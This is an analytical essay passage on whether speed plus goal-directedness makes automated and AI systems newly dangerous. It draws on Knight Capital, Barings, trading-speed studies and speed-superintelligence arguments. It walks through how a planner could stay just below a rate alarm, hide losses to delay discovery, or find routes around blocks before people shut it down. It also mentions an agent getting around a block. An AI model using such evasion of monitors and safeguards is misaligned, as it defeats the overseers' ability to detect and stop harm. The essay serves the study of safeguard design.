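Knight lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. At that rate, stopping after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million. The SEC's account suggests that this estimate is rough, and perhaps too high, because the rate was not constant. While trying to fix the problem, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made them malfunction like the eighth. The final loss also depended on the cost of exiting Knight's unwanted positions, about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold short.

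A faster version of an existing safeguard would almost certainly have been enough at Knight. The unwanted trades piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders. At the average pace, the positions would have passed $2 million in less than a second. Knight already used automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one trading group, but here it relied on people watching a screen that sent no alerts and did not display the limits. Senior staff noticed the positions growing when the market opened but could not quickly tell where they came from. Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails about the error, starting an hour and a half before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.

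The SEC wrote that speed without proper controls "can turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". The remedy was an ordinary control that worked at the speed of the orders. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) draws a similar lesson from the flash crash. Automation helped cause the crash but also helped end it, because the exchange's designers had correctly expected that events might move too fast for people.

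Automatic safeguards have a weakness even against programs without goals. Sandberg warns that a circuit breaker stops the events someone described in advance and may let anything else through, which can create a false sense of security. For example, a breaker that measures price and volume might miss a dangerous change in how assets move together, and making it faster would not help. But the failure would come from the designers' lack of foresight, so a slow process nobody had foreseen could also get past the breaker.

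### A planner that knows where the alarm is

The simple formula fails for a planner because a planner can choose the rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trading system gains whatever other traders lose, that an alarm sounds when those losses reach $2 million a minute, and that someone shuts the system down some time later. The system can take $10 million a minute until someone stops it, or $1.9 million a minute without ever setting off the alarm. Over a 390-minute US stock trading day, the slower plan yields $1.9 million × 390 = $741 million.

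| Response delay after the alarm | Harm from a fixed process at $10 million a minute | Harm from the planner |
|---|---|---|
| 90 minutes | $900 million | $900 million, by going fast |
| 45 minutes | $450 million | $741 million, by staying quiet |
| 5 minutes | $50 million | $741 million, by staying quiet |
| 1 second | Under $0.2 million | $741 million, by staying quiet |

Going fast is the planner's better option only if the regulator takes longer than about 74 minutes to respond. Below that threshold, cutting the delay from 45 minutes to one second makes the regulator much more effective against the fixed process but no more effective against the planner.

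A fixed process could also happen to cost $1.9 million a minute and run all day. But the two behave differently when the regulator lowers the alarm to $1 million a minute. The fixed process now sets it off and, with a five-minute response, costs $9.5 million. The planner slows to just under the new level and still takes nearly $390 million over the day. The alarm setting is now one of the causes of the system's behaviour, which it was not for Knight's faulty server.

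However, the planner has evaded only an alarm that measures the rate. A limit on total losses, say $20 million a day, would stop the quiet plan after about eleven minutes. Such limits are not new, but they would have to cover all of the planner's accounts, because a capable planner might try to spread its trading over several. On the safeguard reading, then, a planner is new in kind relative to the existing safeguards it can avoid triggering while still reaching its goal, but not relative to the others.

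A shorter delay can also prevent a planner's harm completely. Flo, the imaginary trader, profits only if it can buy back its borrowed shares after other funds' forced sales. Suppose the whole trade takes three minutes and the first sale sets off an alarm. If the response takes five minutes, Flo finishes in time. If it takes two, Flo still owes the shares and has made no profit, so if Flo expects this, it will not start. Cutting the delay from five minutes to two reduces the harm from a fixed process by 60%, but it prevents all of Flo's harm, provided that no quieter version of the plan would be profitable.

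Crashes may often depend on speed. A price falls sharply when sales outrun buyers, so selling slowly is a poor way to cause a crash. Waddell & Reed's earlier sale of the same size was slower, and it is not known to have caused one. Theft and data copying can be done slowly because small amounts add up. The argument that a planner would stay below the level that triggers an alarm is therefore weaker for flash crashes than for many of the other dangers they are used to illustrate.

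### Leeson at Barings, and an empty box

A planner can also lengthen the response delay. Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore for the British bank Barings, did this without fast machines. According to the National Library Board's *Collapse of Barings*, the bank's Singapore futures business opened account 88888 in July 1992 to record mistaken trades by inexperienced staff. Leeson used it for unauthorised trading, and by the end of September it held losses of 8.8 million Singapore dollars.

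Leeson's cumulative loss was over £20 million by the end of 1993, over £200 million by the end of 1994 and £827 million after Barings collapsed on 26 February 1995, according to a government statement to the British parliament (Hansard, 1995). He hid the losses throughout with false reports. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) notes that the unauthorised trading went on for more than two years before the bank found it.

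Barings lost an average of about £850,000 a day between the opening of the account and the collapse. Knight lost more than that in an average minute, but Barings lost more in total because it took about two years and eight months to respond, instead of 45 minutes. About three-quarters of the Barings loss came in the last eight weeks, and Human Factors 101's *Barings Bank* says that a quarter of it came on a single day. If somebody had discovered the account at the end of 1994, most of the money would have been safe. Earlier discovery would therefore have limited the damage, but this planner was working to prevent it.

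Barings is weak evidence that planners defeat good safeguards, because the bank hardly had any. The official inquiry, as quoted by The Independent, blamed a failure of controls "of the most basic kind". Leeson was both general manager of the Singapore office and its head trader. His lawyer objected that the investigators had never spoken to Leeson, so the inquiry's account of his motives may be incomplete, though the size and duration of the losses are better established.

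The table sorts real cases by speed and by whether the system, or the person, was pursuing a goal.

| | Goal-free | Goal-directed |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow** | The textbook on flies that two pricing programs pushed past $23 million over several weeks in 2011 | Leeson at Barings, 1992 to 1995 |
| **Fast** | Knight Capital, 2012 | No clear case |

The last category would contain a system that chooses its actions to serve a goal and revises its plan before anyone can stop it. Navinder Sarao's case comes close, but he and his programmers planned over weeks, and only the program was fast. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, the AI worked quickly, but people chose the targets. The OpenAI agent that entered the Medicare portal found its own way around a block, but there is no evidence that it used the months people took to respond.

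There are no real-world cases of speed joined to goals, so claims about the combination rest on reasoning and laboratory results. The absence of cases is not evidence that the combination is harmless, because until recently nobody had systems that could produce them.

### When the combination is worse than its parts

The claim that goals matter more at high speed is a claim about an interaction. Two factors interact if the effect of one depends on the other:

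interaction = (fast with goals − fast without goals) − (slow with goals − slow without goals)

If the interaction between speed and goals is zero, goals add the same amount of harm at any speed. The interaction can't be estimated by comparing Knight and Barings, because the two cases differed in far more than speed and goals. An invented example can show where an interaction might come from.

Suppose an automatic safeguard blocks a system's action after one minute, and people shut the system down for good after 30 minutes. A goal-free system stops when blocked, while a goal-directed one looks for another route, which the safeguard again blocks after a minute. A fast system does $1 million of damage a minute and needs four minutes to find a new route. A system ten times slower does $0.1 million of damage a minute and needs 40 minutes to find one.

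| | Goal-free | Goal-directed |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow** | $0.1 million | $0.1 million |
| **Fast** | $1 million | $6 million |

People shut down the slow planner before it finds a second route, while the fast one gets through six routes. The interaction between speed and goals is (6 − 1) − (0.1 − 0.1) = $5 million. A tenfold increase in speed multiplies the damage by 10 for the system without a goal and by 60 for the system with one.

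If people needed only four minutes instead of 30 to shut down the fast planner, they would stop it just before it found its second route. Its damage would drop to $1 million and the interaction would disappear. So the important question is whether a system can find a way around a block before people can stop it altogether.

### Studies that change only the speed

Two studies have sped up traders without changing their strategies. If speed alone introduced a new mechanism, it should appear in their results.

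In *Too Fast Too Furious* (2012), Cartlidge, Szostek and colleagues ran seven 20-minute markets, each with six people and six trading programs, for a total of 42 human participants. Each trader received orders to buy or sell with a private price limit and tried to make a profit. The programs acted every 0.1 seconds in three runs and every 10 seconds in the other four. All the programs used the same published strategy, Adaptive Aggressive, which adjusts how aggressively it bids according to recent trades. The strategy adapts, but its algorithm was the same in the fast and slow runs.

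The researchers measured efficiency, meaning traders' profit as a share of what they could have made if every trade had happened at the price where supply equals demand.

| | Programs act every 10 seconds | Programs act every 0.1 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Programs' efficiency | 95.7% | 96.6% |
| People's efficiency | 96.3% | 90.6% |
| Whole market | 96.0% | 93.6% |

The extra speed made no significant difference to the programs, but it hurt the people and, through them, the market. Cartlidge and colleagues suspect that people could take slow programs into account, whereas fast ones confused them or went unnoticed. They also expect the effect to shrink as programs make up more of the market. The experiment had only seven runs, all with students, and nothing resembling a crash occurred. Still, the programs did harm even though they had no strategy for exploiting slow people.

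The other study, a Bank of England staff working paper called *The deeds of speed* (Kårvik, Noss and colleagues, 2018), produced crashes in a simulated currency market with five traders who followed fixed rules. Two market makers offered to buy and sell, and offered less when prices moved sharply. A momentum trader bought when the price was rising and sold when it was falling. A fundamental trader bought whenever the price was below its estimate of the true value, and a "noise" trader placed random orders. Kårvik and colleagues tuned the model to a week of sterling-dollar prices from October 2016.

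When all five traded at similar frequencies, prices stayed fairly stable, even though some of the rules tended to amplify price moves. When the researchers let one market maker and the momentum trader act more often, without changing their rules, flash episodes appeared and became more common as the gap in speed grew. These episodes occurred only when the fast market maker withdrew its offers while the fast momentum trader kept selling. A large random order alone was not enough to cause one, and neither was speeding up only one of the two traders.

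The rounds of selling and withdrawal push the price down further when they run faster than the fundamental trader can respond. As a simplified example, suppose each round lowers the price by 0.5%, and the fundamental trader checks the market every ten seconds. If a round also takes ten seconds, the price drops 0.5% before the trader buys. If a round takes one second, the price drops nearly 5%.

In one sense, speed created no new mechanism here. The selling and the withdrawal also occurred in the slow version, but there the fundamental trader arrived in time to stop them, and at speed they went further. Still, the market as a whole did something it had not done before, and a person who cares about outcomes might reasonably call that new. Sandberg calls such a threshold a "cybernetic feedback shift". A controller that reacts quickly enough keeps a system stable, but one that falls behind can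 suddenly do more harm than having no controller, like a helmsman who keeps correcting for where the boat was a moment ago. If the controller and the system speed up equally, stability does not change.

This also explains why a faster safeguard can deal with the problem. Kårvik and colleagues added a circuit breaker to their model that halted trading for five minutes after a sharp move, and flash episodes became rarer. Part of this result follows from the model's design, because the halt caps the fall and they assumed that everyone trades at the same frequency for five minutes afterwards. They also warn that their traders have no profit-maximising goal, and that real traders might change their behaviour once a breaker exists. The model is therefore good evidence of what speed does to fixed strategies, but it doesn't show how an agent that plans would respond to the breaker.

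Adding a goal introduces a different mechanism, because the safeguard then influences what the system does next. People such as Sarao were adapting to safeguards long before AI agents. Doing so within a single fast event would be new. *Machine Spirits* showed that adapting does not require speed.

### What would a much faster mind do with five seconds?

The best-known argument that speed is a difference in kind concerns thinking speed, not trading speed. Bostrom defines a "speed superintelligence" as a mind that can do what a human mind does, only much faster. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes a passage in which Bostrom imagines a simulated human brain running 10,000 times as fast as a biological one. It could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. If a friend dropped a teacup, it could watch the cup fall for several hours, and have time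 to order a replacement and take a nap before the cup landed. (A fall of one metre takes about 0.45 seconds, which would seem like an hour and a quarter, but the example still illustrates the difference in speed.) At a million times human speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day.

To a mind running about 10,000 times faster than a human's, the five-second trading pause during the 2010 flash crash would last almost 14 hours. In 14 hours, a good human trader could study the order book, work out who would have to sell next and write a program for the reopening.

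The AI researcher Andrew Critch uses a similar comparison to explain AI risk. In *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps*, he describes pausing a conversation to show a film in which people hardly seem to move. He then asks the other person to imagine AI systems making decisions 10 million times faster than people for a year, which would be 10 million years from the systems' point of view. Humans would seem to them like plants or rocks. He had tried the comparison on about 30 people and found that it made them think harder about what could go wrong, which shows that it is persuasive but not that it is accurate.

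The figure of 10 million is the weakest part. A commenter on the post traces it to dividing the speed of a computer chip, about a billion cycles a second, by the roughly 100 times a second that a brain cell can fire. But this compares the speed of components rather than whole minds, and a language model needs an enormous number of chip operations for each word. GPT-6 Astra acts more slowly than a person playing a computer game. Commenters on the post find a speed-up of 100 times easier to believe.

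Other commenters reply that speed only multiplies what a system can already do, and often by less than expected. Physical actions are hard to speed up. Moving a drone 100 times faster would take about 10,000 times the energy, because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed. An AI that needs people's help also has to wait for them. Sandberg adds that a fast decision still depends on information, which may arrive no sooner than before. Critch grants that speed is neither necessary nor sufficient for danger.

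Defenders of the argument have two good answers. First, being even 100 times faster is a huge advantage in a contest, and one commenter asks readers to imagine a war in which one side gets only four days a year. Second, a fast mind could use its time to become better in other ways. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter, explains his distinction between what a mind can do directly and what it can eventually do by building other minds. Speed might lead indirectly to abilities that no amount of faster human thinking would provide, but only if the mind can do research and has some reason to do it.

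Both sides' arguments therefore support the combination of speed and goals as the new element better than speed alone. The minds in Bostrom's and Critch's examples can already plan, and Critch's also have goals. Running the 2010 selling program on a computer 10,000 times as fast would have given it nothing to do during the pause, because its rule included no way to use the time. Bostrom seems to agree. He calls the threat from the programs in the crash "fundamentally different" from the one a superintelligence would pose, although he thinks useful lessons can be drawn from the crash about unexpected interactions and automatic safeguards.

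The reply about physical limits is weaker for markets than for drones, because a trade is only a message. The reply about information is stronger, because during a halt there are no new trades to learn from and other traders can cancel or change their orders until the last moment. A mind with 14 hours to prepare could plan for many possible reopenings, but it would still have to wait the full five seconds to learn which one it faced.
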